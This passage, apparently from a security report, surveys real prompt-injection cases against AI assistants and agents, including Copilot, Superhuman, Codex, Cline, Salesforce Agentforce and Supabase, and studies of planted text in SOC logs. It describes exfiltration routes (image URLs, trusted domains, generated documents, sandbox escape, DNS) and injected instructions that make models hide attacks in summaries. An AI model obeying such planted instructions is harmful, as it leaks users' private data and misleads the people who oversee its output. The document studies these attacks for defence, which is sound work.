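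Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Victims would have had trouble noticing an attack, but Microsoft was better placed to check because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. The title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" attack of its kind. It targeted a real product, but only researchers are known to have used it.

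Willison described EchoLeak as an extended variant of leaks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, so it was less new than some headlines suggested. Its main advance was that nobody had to click anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a suitable question, but an attack on the morning agent would not require one.

### Superhuman

Superhuman is an email program with a built-in AI assistant. PromptArmor, which monitors AI products for security risks, tested the assistant and described the results in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant retrieved everything from the past hour, including an unopened message from the testers, and followed the instructions in that message.

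This request made the attacker's task easier than in EchoLeak. A summary of the last hour covers every email that came in, so the attacker's email didn't have to match the topic of a question. Summarizing recent email is also one of the most common things people ask an email assistant to do.

The assistant had access to the rest of the inbox. PromptArmor extracted the full text of several sensitive financial, legal and medical emails in a single answer. In another test, it obtained parts of more than 40 emails at once.

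Superhuman's content security policy allowed images from the Google domain that hosts Google Docs. The same domain hosts Google Forms, which stores submissions for the form's owner to read. An image request could therefore send private mail to an attacker's form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, identifies the rule allowing images from this domain as the root cause.

PromptArmor also found a route that the policy did not cover. Superhuman's assistant could open any web page, for instance to answer questions about the news. An injected instruction could make it open a URL on the attacker's server that contained the user's private data. The rule about images in the user's browser did not apply, because the assistant itself made the request.

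Two of the company's other products show how much the danger depends on whether an assistant handles untrusted text and private data together. Superhuman Go reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail, Outlook and the payment company Stripe. In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user asked it about a page of customer reviews and whether anything in their email would help answer the bad ones. Instructions on the page made the assistant leak financial figures from the user's email. Grammarly's document assistant had a similar flaw with images, but it appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely have had both a stranger's text and confidential information to work with.

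PromptArmor sent its first report on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman acknowledged it the same day, switched off the vulnerable features the following Monday and released its first patch the next day. It released more patches on 18 December and, after PromptArmor reported further problems, on 11 January 2026. The two companies had agreed to disclose the flaws on 12 January. PromptArmor reports only its own tests and does not mention any real victims.

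### Between Superhuman and ReLeak

In April 2026, PromptArmor told OpenAI about a leak in Codex nearly identical to the one Superhuman had fixed. Codex is a coding agent that OpenAI had extended to everyday office work. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes a user who asked the agent to sort through their email. A message from an outside sender made Codex display an image whose URL sent other emails, including legal correspondence and financial plans, to a Google form. Codex did not show the emails to the user while it worked, so the user could not spot the suspicious one. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time PromptArmor published the report on 21 May.

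Later that month, Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, discussed a leak from another office agent. Microsoft let Copilot Cowork send email to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could leak data when the user opened them, even though the user was already allowed to see their contents, because they could contain images from outside websites. The leaked data could include ready-made download links to files in OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage, which the attacker could use to get whole documents.

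The morning agent could have this problem too. It sends its digest only to the firm's own staff, but if the digest can display images hosted elsewhere, opening it sends a request to an outside server.

The security company Varonis found two flaws in Microsoft's Copilot that could leak data after one click. Reprompt affected the personal version, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. SearchLeak affected the business version, and TechRadar reports that it exposed the user's inbox and files in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. It used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to get the data out.

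Reports disagree on SearchLeak's severity score. TechRadar writes that Microsoft gave it 10 out of 10, while The Next Web says that both Microsoft's own record and the US national vulnerability database list it as 6.5. The Next Web's figure is more convincing because the article names the records. It also explains that the score was lower because the attack needed a click. Microsoft still classed the flaw as critical.

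### ReLeak

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), announced on 3 December 2026, describes three new ways to steal data from Copilot without a click. It comes from the team that found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, whose company became part of Cato Networks in September 2025. Each attack begins much as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks an ordinary work question. Copilot can then use whatever the employee has permission to see. The attacks differ in how they get the data out.

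One of them used images again. Faisal (2026) explains in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Copilot put confidential information into an image address. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched it from the attacker's server, as the Teams service had done in EchoLeak. SearchLeak had used a similar channel a few months earlier, but it required a click.

Another attack used an email to make Copilot, which can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, save a document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's servers process new files in the background, and this processing sent the data out. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in the tests the leak came one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. Checking Copilot's answer for suspicious images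 or links would not have revealed the leak.

The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs to analyse data or draw charts. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic can enter or leave. The researchers got around this restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and scored it 8.6 out of 10, up from an initial 7.4.

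Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. Microsoft fixed the code interpreter on 17 September, the generated documents on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November, all on its own servers. The last fix came 12 to 16 weeks after the report. Superhuman acted much faster, but by turning features off, which is harder for a product with as many business customers as Copilot.

Cato, which discovered the vulnerability, knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. Its statement is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak because Cato can't see Microsoft's logs.

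Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. With this kind of automation, many more people could attempt searches for such flaws that once took a specialist team months. Defenders can use the same method to test a product before they release it.

Agents that customers build with Copilot Studio can also use the code interpreter, and Copilot Studio's triggers can start an agent when mail arrives. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaw affected those agents. If it did, an email could have started the agent and supplied the instructions without an employee asking it anything.

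Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has a commercial reason to think so. But the facts support at least part of the complaint. Microsoft's protections against injected instructions stopped none of the three attacks, a year and a half after the same team had first reported the problem.

### A permitted route out

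Most of these leaks passed through something that the designers had deliberately allowed.

| Case | What the design allowed | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Images through a Microsoft Teams service | The service fetched from outside addresses |
| Superhuman, mail summary | Images from a Google domain | The domain also stored form entries |
| Superhuman, web search | Opening web pages | The assistant could open any address |
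| Copilot Cowork | Mail to the user's own inbox | The mail could load outside images |
| ReLeak, images | Images through Bing | Bing fetched from outside addresses |
| ReLeak, documents | Saving files to company storage | Background processing sent out data in a link |
| ReLeak, code | Running code in a sandbox | The sandbox failed to block the network |

Microsoft had forbidden the route through the code interpreter, but the sandbox failed to enforce the rule. In the other cases the software worked as designed, and the mistake was in what the designers had permitted.

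A list of trusted domains is a poor guide to where data can safely be sent, because it is based on who owns a server rather than what the server does with a request. A domain that belongs to Microsoft or Google may host dozens of services, and one of them may fetch pages on request or store what strangers send it. A safer test is whether an outsider could ever read something sent to the domain, directly or through another server. Large companies' domains often fail this test, even though designers are most likely to trust them.

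The surest remedy for image leaks is to stop displaying outside images in an assistant's answers. Users would lose some charts and product pictures, which seems a minor loss in an email assistant. This change would have prevented the image leaks in EchoLeak, Superhuman and ReLeak, but not the leaks through web search, documents or code. Designers need to examine each new ability separately, and may also have to remove some tools from agents that read mail.

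Vendors concentrate on these routes partly because they can close them. For one malicious email to cause a leak, the assistant has to retrieve it, the model has to obey it, and a route for the data to leave has to be open. A better filter only makes the model less likely to obey, and an attacker can keep trying. If no route is open, the data can't leak however many times the attacker tries. But it is hard to know that every route is closed, as the eighteen months between the publication of EchoLeak and ReLeak showed.

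### Phishing mail written for two readers

Researchers caused all the leaks described so far, but criminals have started to target email assistants too, according to the email security company Barracuda. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that Barracuda described on 7 October 2026. The emails combined an ordinary phishing attempt with hidden instructions to the recipient's AI assistant.

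The sample that Barracuda analysed looked like internal correspondence, with the same address for sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge senders by reputation. Authenticating the sender would show where such a message came from, but not whether its text is safe for a model to read. The message included a password-protected attachment, which security software can't easily inspect, and the text gave the password. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or a malware infection.

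The instructions gave the attacker a second chance to get the attachment opened. If the recipient ignored the email, the assistant might still describe it as genuine or urgent in its summary of the inbox. People may believe their own assistant more readily than an unexpected message.

Barracuda also described an invoice email containing instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to its summary. The task was to change a supplier's bank details, so that an employee would send the next payment to the criminals. In another example, a job applicant's CV contained instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate full marks.

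These attacks succeed if the assistant gives an employee a false summary and the employee acts on it, so they don't need a way to send data out. Blocking outside images would have stopped most of the leaks above but would have no effect on these attacks.

Barracuda found that criminals have sent emails containing instructions for AI systems, but its findings don't show that an assistant obeyed them. Mascellino reports what the hidden text could make an assistant do, but gives no case in which an assistant produced the false summary or an employee paid the wrong account. A copy of a commercial assistant's summary of one of these emails would be much stronger evidence. Barracuda also didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

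| Kind of evidence | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| Criminals' mail carried instructions for an assistant | Barracuda's campaign |
| An assistant obeyed an email in a researcher's test | EchoLeak, Superhuman, Codex, ReLeak |
| An assistant obeyed a criminal's email and harmed its user | No public case appears to exist as of December 2026 |

As with RSS feeds, the lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety. An employee who acted on a false summary might blame the phishing email rather than the assistant. Criminals may also have little need for the technique while ordinary phishing still works. But adding a few lines for the assistant takes almost no effort, so even a low success rate could make it worthwhile. If a gang sends 100,000 emails, one recipient in ten uses an assistant that reads them, and the model follows the added instructions 2 percent of the time, the result would be 200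 misleading summaries. The 2 percent is a guess, close to the rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured for instructions on web pages.

Barracuda has an interest in the finding. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) presented the company's email protection as a way to keep up with threats such as prompt injection. A month before the October report, BizTech Magazine (2026) published advice from Barracuda's Brian Downey that small and medium-sized businesses should "double down on email security" as they adopt AI assistants. The report may still be accurate, and a company that filters mail for many customers is well placed to see new kinds of attack. But Barracuda's interest makes the missing numbers more important, because the same headline could describe a handful of messages or a large campaign.

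PromptArmor and Cato also sell security products, but the companies whose products they criticised fixed the flaws despite having a strong incentive to dispute the findings. Nobody with a similar incentive has checked Barracuda's claim.

Barracuda's advice includes removing hidden text before the model processes an email, looking for suspicious instructions, checking the assistant's output, and requiring a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Human approval is the most useful of these against the invoice scam because it can stop the fraud even if the injection works. But the employee has to confirm the new bank details without relying on the assistant's summary, such as by calling the supplier on a number the firm already had.

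## Support tickets, code issues and web forms

A company with a support desk can't discard messages from unknown senders, because it would lose messages from many of its customers. Open-source issue trackers, where anyone with an account can report a bug, and website forms for pricing questions also have to accept messages from strangers.

Sorting these queues is tedious and never ends, so it is an obvious job for an agent. But the agent needs access to be useful. It has to look up an order to answer a customer about a refund, and it has to read the code to judge a bug report. It often gets this access through an account with a staff member's rights. A stranger with no rights in the system can then send text to an agent that has many, which creates the conditions for a confused deputy.

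Legitimate tickets also contain many instructions. A good bug report lists the commands that reproduce the fault, and a customer may ask to change a delivery address. An agent can't ignore every request in a ticket, because handling requests is its job. A malicious request in a ticket can look like routine work, unlike the absurd instructions common on web pages.

Text from a queue can also end up in other systems. Companies often connect Zendesk, a customer-support system, to Jira, which software teams use to track tasks, so that a support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. Willison (2025), in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity in which the text of such a ticket led the coding assistant Cursor to look for a secret in the company's code and send it to an outside website. A developer would have seen the ticket as an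 item in the company's own tracker, although a stranger wrote it. The morning agent creates the same risk whenever it files a ticket based on an overnight email, because a colleague's agent may read that ticket later.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installations. Users report bugs by opening issues in its GitHub repository. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a separate agent to triage those issues and save the maintainers from writing the first response. It started Anthropic's Claude whenever someone opened an issue, so anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it.

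The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that an attacker could take control of this agent through the text of an issue. On 1 January 2026 he reported the vulnerability through GitHub's private channel and emailed Cline's security address, but nobody answered, according to *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026). He emailed a developer on 8 January, after another researcher had raised the matter in Cline's Discord chat, and messaged the chief executive on 18 January. He received a ticket number after sending a last email on 7 February.

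Khan published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent and began replacing its credentials within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan that they held working credentials for publishing Cline on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and on OpenVSX, which distributes add-ons for code editors. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and that an audit of every release since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised.

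One token still worked, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February someone used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. Cline's advisory in GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) confirms that the program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, a company that monitors software registries, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated seven minutes later. Developers and automated build systems downloaded the bad version about 4,000 times in those eight hours.

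The damage seems to have been small. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Likhith considered it more serious because OpenClaw's access to files, credentials and the command line would give an attacker a lasting foothold. But OpenClaw would have to be running for that to happen, and nobody has shown that the release started it, so Plate's rating has better support. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline found no evidence that user data had leaked. Cline also reports that the attack never affected its editor extensions.

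SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same release could have done more harm by putting password-stealing software on every machine that installed it. SafeDep thinks whoever published it wanted to prove the attack was possible.

### From sorting issues to publishing software

Cline gave its triage agent no release credentials, and on GitHub the agent could only read the code and write to issues. But it also had a tool for running commands on the machine where it worked. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, points out that the agent's prompt included the issue title, so a stranger's words reached the model in the same message as the maintainers' instructions. If the model obeyed the stranger's words, the stranger could run programs on that machine. Khan reports that Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed every time he tried this on a copy of the repository, but he doesn't say how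 many times he tried.

The only secret within direct reach was the key that Cline used to access Claude. The release credentials were in a different job, which built and published a test version of Cline every night. Both jobs had access to a cache that GitHub shares among the automated jobs on a project's main branch, which stores files so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. Any of those jobs can write to the cache, even one that doesn't need it. The nightly job loaded software components from the cache, so files that someone had altered through the triage agent could run in the job that held the release credentials.

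Those credentials weren't limited to test versions either. OpenVSX and Microsoft's marketplace for editor extensions issue tokens per publisher rather than per extension, and Cline published its nightly and ordinary extensions under the same publisher name. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release, which reduced the exposure. But that rule applied only to Cline's own release process, and someone with the token could publish straight to the registry, as happened on 17 February.

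Khan recommended that Cline take away the agent's command tool, keep release jobs off the cache, and use separate packages and scoped credentials for nightly versions. Any one of these changes would have blocked the route to an ordinary release. Using the cache had saved the nightly job only a few minutes. But someone reviewing only the triage job could easily have missed the danger, because its settings contained no reference to releases.

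After 9 February, Cline made a mistake unrelated to AI when it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's list of the organisation's tokens and saw no active ones, but the list didn't include the exposed token. Khan had passed on a warning that a token still worked, and Cline later admitted to him that it should have investigated more carefully instead of treating the job as finished.

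A newer system, trusted publishing, is supposed to make such tokens unnecessary. The registry checks the identity of the build job that submits a release, so the project has no secret to store. But Optimism, a blockchain developer that moved its own packages to this system, warns that npm still accepts a valid old token from anywhere unless the project configures it to reject them all. Accounts differ on when Cline adopted trusted publishing. SafeDep lists it among the repairs after the incident, while Likhith reproduces a registry record that shows earlier releases already using it. If Likhith is right, the old token still worked after Cline had adopted the safer method.

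The change of method helped outsiders spot the bad release. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* notes that the release came from a different publisher account and lacked the usual signed record of where the package was built. StepSecurity's alert relied on the same two signs.

### What Cline has confirmed

News reports generally present the whole incident as one attack that began with an issue title. The Hacker News writes that Khan's scenario "is exactly what happened". Cline itself confirms that the triage agent was vulnerable and explains how an attacker could have gone on to obtain the release credentials, but does not say that this happened. SafeDep writes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

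| Link in the chain | Basis |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could inject instructions into the triage agent | Confirmed by Cline |
| The triage job shared a cache with the nightly release job | Confirmed by Cline |
| Someone tried the attack on 28 January | Outside investigation of a public issue |
| Altered files reached the nightly job around 31 January | Khan's inference from failed runs |
| The attacker got the npm token this way | Inferred from the order of events |
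| Cline deleted the wrong token, and someone used the exposed one | Confirmed by Cline |

The date of 28 January comes from *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, an investigation that began within hours of Cline's advisory and used an AI tool to search public records. It found an issue on Cline's tracker whose title matched one of Khan's tests. Khan had tested the attack only on his own copy of the repository, and the investigation concludes that someone saw the test there and reused it before he published. The first findings needed clarifying because two of the accounts involved turned out to be Khan's. The issue shows that someone attempted the attack, but not how Claude responded.

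Khan then found more evidence in the nightly job's public logs. Several runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in an unusual way that matched the traces of a demonstration tool he had released. He thought the triage agent was the most obvious way in but couldn't be sure.

There is strong evidence that the attacker exploited the agent. The issue came first, then the odd failures, then an anonymous claim to hold a working npm token. The claim was plausible because Cline had left a token active, and a week later someone used it. An unrelated leak in the same three weeks would be quite a coincidence. Still, the AI Incident Database is right to say that the attacker "reportedly" exploited the agent. A log of the commands Claude ran during the 28 January triage run would settle most of the question.

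If the attacker got in through that run, Cline had 27 days to prevent the theft by acting on Khan's report. The repair took half an hour once someone read the report. Khan's experience also suggests that researchers should keep their tests private, since his test may have given the attacker the method.

### Salesforce's web forms

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which holds a company's records of its customers, prospects and deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a public website and saves each entry in the CRM as a "lead", or possible customer. Conference attendees might fill one in, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Companies can then process the leads with agents they build on Agentforce, another Salesforce product.

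In July 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, that let a stranger use this form to steal data from the CRM. In its test, Noma put instructions for the agent in the form's description field. When an employee asked Agentforce to deal with the new lead, the agent also collected email addresses from the CRM and sent them out in an image request, as in EchoLeak. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, which had found EchoLeak, called ForcedLeak a variant of that flaw.

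Salesforce allowed such requests to go only to a list of trusted addresses, but one domain on the list had expired. According to The Hacker News (2025), anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Unlike Microsoft's list in EchoLeak, Salesforce's failed because nobody had checked that the company still owned every domain on it.

The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. According to the timeline in Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025), Noma reported it on 28 July, and Salesforce acknowledged the report three days later and released its fix on 8 September. Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside the trusted list. In its alert to customers, it described this restriction as a way to keep data in after an injection has succeeded. A Salesforce spokesperson told SecurityWeek that prompt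 injection "remains a complex and evolving area".

Seven months later, in April 2026, Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) described a new attack through the public lead form. An Agentforce agent treated text from the form as trusted instructions and emailed lead data out. A list of trusted web addresses does not stop an agent from sending data by email. The researchers, from Capsule Security, found a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where an entry in a SharePoint form could trigger an agent and make it email customer data to an attacker. Both companies issued patches.

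OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies these flaws as having caused direct harm and says they were "exploited in practice". This is probably a mistake, because the summary is AI-generated and names no victim, and Security Boulevard describes only what the researchers showed to be possible.

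In September 2026, Zenity published a third attack through the same form, called SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the agent followed the planted instructions while processing the lead as usual, without anyone at the company clicking anything. It looked up other companies' names and deal sizes in the CRM. The data then left through DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names, bypassing the trusted-address control that Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak. Zenity reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing it on 18 August. Poireault quotes no comment from Salesforce.

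Three research teams got customer data out of Agentforce through a public form in about a year. Salesforce's known fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed restrict where an agent's output can go. They help, but the agent still reads strangers' text while it has broad access to the CRM. Zenity noted that its instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. An agent that handles one new lead seldom needs to know the size of another customer's deal, so much of this access could be removed without making the agent less useful.

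### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, General Analysis, a company that tests the security of AI systems, showed that a support ticket could expose a whole database. The demonstration targeted a setup built on Supabase, which provides databases for websites and apps. Supabase also publishes a connector that lets a coding assistant work with a database directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving tools to language models.

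In the scenario, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Customers write these tickets, and the company stores them in the same database as its private data. Supabase can normally keep the two apart with row-level security, rules that determine which rows each user may see. But Cursor connects through an account that is exempt from these rules, as Willison (2025) explains in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. Cursor follows instructions in one of the tickets, reads private data and writes it into that ticket, where the customer who filed it can read it.

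The attack needed no image, link or outside server to send data out, because the ticket itself was a channel back to the attacker. A control like Salesforce's trusted-address list would therefore not have blocked it. Any support agent that can reply to customers has such a channel and can't do its job without it.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) accepts most of the criticism. Supabase knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It objected that the connector doesn't bypass row-level security, but conceded that the connector may run with higher privileges and did so in this case. That distinction would make no difference to a victim, because the security rules applied to everyone except the assistant.

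Supabase had already tried to make the model resist injected commands. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in the data, tested this on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures lowered the risk, but Supabase concluded that they were not enough. It also offers a read-only mode, which would have prevented the assistant from writing the stolen data into the ticket. But a model in that mode can still read private data, and Supabase warns that it may reveal the data in some other way.

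Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, the real data of a live service. Developers can give the agent a test copy or anonymised records instead. But Supabase admits that many people who build apps with AI have no separate test database and work directly on the live one. The advice also helps little when a company wants an agent to answer its customers, because customers' tickets are production data.

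Supabase also recommends that a person approve each tool call, but warns that users get tired of doing so. If an agent makes five calls for each ticket, a queue of 100 tickets requires 500 approvals, and few people would read the last hundred carefully. The rule David C cites would fit support work better. An assistant working on one customer's ticket would have only that customer's rights, and row-level security would then protect everyone else's data. Supabase was planning a version of its connector that follows a project's existing access rules, which would make this easier to build.

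### Four cases side by side

| Case | Who could write | What the agent could do | What was lost | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Anyone with a GitHub account | Run commands on a machine that shared a cache with the release job | An npm token, probably by this route, which led to about 4,000 downloads of an unauthorised release | Cline removed the agent, took caching out of its release jobs and, at the second attempt, revoked the token |
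| ForcedLeak | Anyone who could fill in a public form | Query the CRM and display images | No known loss outside Noma's test | Salesforce recovered the expired domain and blocked untrusted addresses |
| SalesBleed | Anyone who could fill in a public form | Query the CRM and display links or images | No known loss outside Zenity's test | Salesforce closed the way around its address control |
| Supabase | Any customer who could file a ticket | Read and write the whole database | No known loss outside the demonstration | Supabase added warnings and advised against connecting agents to live data |

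Cline is the only one of the four cases in which someone outside a test suffered harm, and the only one that happened largely in public. Outsiders pieced together most of the story from the issue, the failed nightly runs and the registry's records, which were all public. A company's CRM is private, so if a criminal had used a lead form to copy a list of customers, the evidence would be in the company's own records. The company might never look for it, or might prefer not to publish what it found. The absence of known victims at Salesforce's customers is therefore much weaker evidence that no attack took place than it would be for an open-source project.

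Those companies can at least check for attempted injections, because a CRM normally keeps what people typed into its forms, while a web page can change overnight. After ForcedLeak, The Hacker News passed on advice to search existing leads for entries with unusual instructions. Such a search would miss careful wording, and an entry that contains instructions doesn't prove that an agent obeyed them. But it would show whether anyone had tried, which nobody outside those companies knows for Agentforce.

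## Security logs and threat intelligence

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their computers for signs of attack. The team works from logs, which are computer records of events such as logins, web requests and errors. A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers the logs in one searchable place and raises an alert when an event matches a rule.

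Most alerts are false alarms, because the rules that trigger them are broad. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) reports that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that a negligible fraction turn out to be break-ins. Junior analysts close the alerts that look harmless and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues. Wrongly closing an alert is usually worse than wrongly passing one on, because nobody may ever look at a closed alert again.

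SOCs also subscribe to threat intelligence, which *CTIConnect* (2025) defines as evidence-based knowledge about existing or emerging threats. Some feeds list indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and domain names that attackers have used. Others carry reports by security companies, notices of new vulnerabilities, or posts from social media and hacker forums. Ordinary software can search the logs for listed addresses, but someone has to read the reports.

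Language models now do some of this reading. They label alerts as harmless or malicious, summarise incidents, recommend responses, and extract indicators from long reports for other software to use. Some are agents that search the SIEM themselves before deciding whether to close an alert.

### Sorting alerts when nobody interferes

These agents make many mistakes even when no attacker is trying to mislead them. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and gave an agent built on GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a real attack sequence. They tried five common ways of organising the agent's work, and the best one missed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

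Having the agents do more work didn't improve their decisions. In one version the agent reviewed its own decisions, which corrected 16 wrong ones but made 79 correct ones wrong. The agents also tended to treat an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. In four of the five versions, they closed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts for which their searches found nothing.

The researchers then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to send it to a person. It missed only 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to a person, barely more than the 18 percent that were real attacks. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may perform worse on others.

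Newer models also seem to be better at triage. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared four models on 135 alerts and found that GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms while still catching most real attacks. GPT-4o mini and the other less advanced models did consistently worse.

These error rates make manipulation hard to spot. If an agent closes a real alert, the SOC can't assume that someone tricked it, because the agent might have made the same mistake anyway.

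### Evidence that intruders write

A web server's log typically records the time of each request, the address it came from, the page requested and the browser the visitor claimed to be using. The server measures the time itself, but the visitor supplies the page request and the browser's name, and can put almost any text in them. The same is true of the username in a failed login. An intruder therefore writes part of the evidence the SOC uses to investigate the intrusion.

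Logs are an unusually easy route for indirect prompt injection. An attacker has to get an email past a spam filter, but a server logs a request whether or not it succeeds, and often flags the ones it blocks. A SOC can't solve the problem by discarding suspicious entries, because those are the ones it most needs to read. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should routinely assume that attackers can insert text word for word into the records a model analyses.

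Attackers have already written text for a SOC's models to read. Nakajima's *The Dark Side of Autonomy* mentions malware that carried text aimed at AI analysts.

### Forty-eight tests on one model

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how much such text can change a model's conclusions. They generated artificial logs of attacks and ordinary activity, and planted text in the malicious ones. They then asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. The model had no tools, so the planted text could affect only what it wrote.

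Pandey and Bhujang planted four kinds of text: blunt commands, false claims of authority, imitations of the system's own formatting, and commands disguised as technical data. They tested each kind on each task with four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions with 120 malicious logs each. They counted an injection as successful if the model labelled an attack harmless, left it out of a summary or played it down, or advised against acting on it.

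| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
| Tags around each field and a warning not to trust it | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and a filter for suspicious phrases | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and a fixed set of answers | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

The averages make the model look safer than it was, because half of the attacks hardly ever worked, and an attacker who knew this would have no reason to use them. Commands made to look like technical data failed every time, and blunt commands never changed a label. Attacks that used false authority or imitated formatting succeeded on average about 51 percent of the time without a defence and 24 percent with the strongest one.

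The defence that worked best on average did not work best against every type of attack. False claims of authority changed 15 percent of labels when the model was given tags and a warning, but 33 percent when it also had to choose from a fixed set of answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that limiting the answers comes too late, because the model has already misread the log by then.

Summarising was the task most vulnerable to injection. Injections that imitated formatting succeeded in 96 percent of summaries with no defence and in 38 percent with fixed answers. The model usually left out the attack or described it mildly. It almost never called these logs harmless outright, so a check that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all the failures. Injections succeeded less often when the model recommended a response, but each success meant the model advised taking no action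 against a real attack.

Pandey and Bhujang give no results for the same malicious logs without planted text, although the failure of the blunt commands suggests that the model could easily recognise these attacks. They also tested 80 harmless logs in each condition but don't report how many false alarms the model raised. A defence could therefore have lowered the injections' success rate partly by making the model more likely to flag any log, including harmless ones.

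Nakajima, of the Japanese IT company NTT DATA, got better results from a fixed format. He tested four larger models on forensic work, which means examining a computer after a suspected break-in. When the request specified a strict answer format, planted text hid the evidence in 0 to 12 percent of trials, depending on the model. With looser requests, the rate was as high as 100 percent. A strict format is easy to ask for, but the strict request also gave the model more detailed steps to follow, which may explain some of the difference.

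### Five small models and a search step

In the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, researchers built a summariser that used retrieval-augmented generation, so it had to find the relevant logs before summarising them. They ran it with five small open models: Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini. An attack succeeded if the summary directed the analyst to the attacker's email address, which happened in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1 percent).

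That overall figure depends heavily on how many logs the researchers put in the collection. They tested three collection sizes, with three versions of the planted text at each size.

| Logs in the collection | Average success rate across the three versions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% |
| 50 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 0.4% |

The highest rate for any one version was 60.4 percent, with one planted log among ten. If the researchers had tested only collections of 100 logs, they might have concluded that the attack was almost harmless.

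In two of the nine conditions, the search step never retrieved the planted log, so the 0 percent success rates there do not show whether the models would have resisted it. In other conditions with 50 or 100 logs, the models received the planted text every time and still rarely or never followed it. The surrounding logs may have drawn their attention away.

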